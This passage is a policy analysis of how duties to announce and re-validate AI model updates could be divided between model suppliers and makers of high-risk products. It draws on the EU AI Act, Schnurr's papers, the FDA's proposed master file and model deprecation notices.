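The argument for putting duties on suppliers is that a maker can't prepare for a change it doesn't know about. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion to his CERRE paper on modified systems, distinguishes information that suppliers send unprompted from information that makers request. Information about updates belongs in the first group, because a maker may not know there is anything to ask about.

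Schnurr suggests that suppliers could share information such as how well the model performs, how its performance varies between settings, and what might make it worse. They could also pass on reports of serious incidents in other products that use the same model, since a supplier with thousands of customers may easily spot a pattern in faults that one maker would see as isolated complaints. A maker that uses an API usually can't see the supplier's logs, which it may need for an investigation.

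Schnurr proposes that suppliers pass on updates when they become available, but if an update takes effect the same day, the maker has no time to test it first. A contract should therefore specify a minimum period between notice of a change and the change itself.

Notice may also fail to reach the right company. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves. Some platforms set their own retirement dates. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4 on June 15. The data company Snowflake planned to drop the model on May 1, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*. A Snowflake customer who relied on Anthropic's announcement would have expected the model to remain available for 62 days instead of 17.

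When a supplier retires a model, companies that build products on it have to warn their own customers. Make, which sells software for automating office work, told users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using the retired models would fail.

The main objection to heavier duties on suppliers is that they might withhold their models from high-risk products. Schnurr warns that this may happen if the duties seem uncertain or excessive, and that medicine would then lose some of the most valuable applications. A supplier also can't do the product maker's testing. Even with a year's notice and full documentation, a pharmacy would still have to check that its chatbot gave the right doses.

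### Divide the duty by contract or law

A rule could divide responsibility between the supplier and the maker. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* bases this division on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under those principles, the supplier would have to announce changes because it controls them, and the maker would have to test them because it can best foresee how they will affect its users.

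The EU AI Act comes closest to answering this question. The maker of a high-risk product remains responsible for meeting the Act's requirements. Article 25(4) requires the maker and its suppliers to have a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

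The Act doesn't specify how much notice a supplier must give of an update. CERRE finds it "largely silent" on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could include a notice period and a ban on unannounced changes.

It is also unclear who has to sign an agreement. A hiring company might buy its software from a vendor that uses Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model. The vendor may have no contract with OpenAI. Schnurr suggests that each company make an agreement with its direct supplier, which would collect information from its own supplier. That is more practical than asking the vendor to find and sign up every company involved, although each step could delay a notice. These agreements also can't cover every service that an AI agent finds and uses while working, since a search engine's operator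 may never know that the engine has become part of a high-risk product.

Schnurr would limit Article 25(4) to suppliers whose direct contract with the maker covers the high-risk product. That would protect companies that don't know where their models end up, but it wouldn't help the hospital. The vendors of the risk score and the alarm may each have a contract with the hospital but not with each other. The hospital would need to require each vendor, by contract, to announce updates.

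He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they had accepted such a use. The Act already lets the original provider of a whole AI system avoid some duties this way, but it has no matching exemption for component suppliers. In March 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalize breaches. This was a draft position for talks with member states, not the final law.

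### The FDA's master file

The FDA's 2026 discussion paper keeps the duty to re-validate on the device maker, which must evaluate the finished device and not just the model inside it. The paper asks how makers should detect and evaluate changes initiated by a model's developer and, according to Covington, mentions contracts and technical controls as possible tools. A maker could try to include a supplier's updates in a predetermined change control plan, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says they may be hard to specify in advance.

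The FDA also suggests that a supplier could help its customers without revealing trade secrets to them by voluntarily giving the agency a confidential master file on its model. The file might cover the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients, and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. The FDA wouldn't be approving the model, and the maker would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

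If 40 makers used the same model, the FDA could read one full account of it instead of 40 partial ones. But the file would inform only the FDA. If a supplier updated its file before telling its customers about a change, the FDA could learn of the change before the companies that had to test for it. The commitment to announce updates is therefore the most useful part for re-validation, provided that makers can see and enforce it.

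Suppliers may not take part. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics thinks a supplier could use the file to attract medical customers. That might work for a company that wants to specialize in medicine, but device makers may be too small a share of a large supplier's business to matter.

### Which incidents and costs would decide it

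The choice between these rules depends partly on why products fail after a supplier changes the model. If in most cases the supplier gave good notice and the maker didn't test, regulators should enforce the maker's duty more strictly. If most failures followed unannounced changes, requiring suppliers to give notice would do more good. If makers usually started testing but ran out of time, suppliers should keep old versions running for longer.

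If 500 makers each spent $40,000 on re-validation when a supplier retired a model version, the retirement would cost them $20 million in total. If the supplier could run the old version for another year for $5 million, the makers might reasonably pay for it. Regulators would also need to know how often different makers find the same regressions, because the more they overlap, the more work the supplier could save by finding those faults once and publishing them. If suppliers responded to new duties by banning medical uses, the lost benefits would count against the duties.

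Public records don't yet provide these figures. Schnurr suggests a shared industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, because existing AI incident databases rely largely on user reports. To help with this question, each entry would need to include the model version, the date the supplier gave notice, the date of the change, and whether the maker had finished testing by then.
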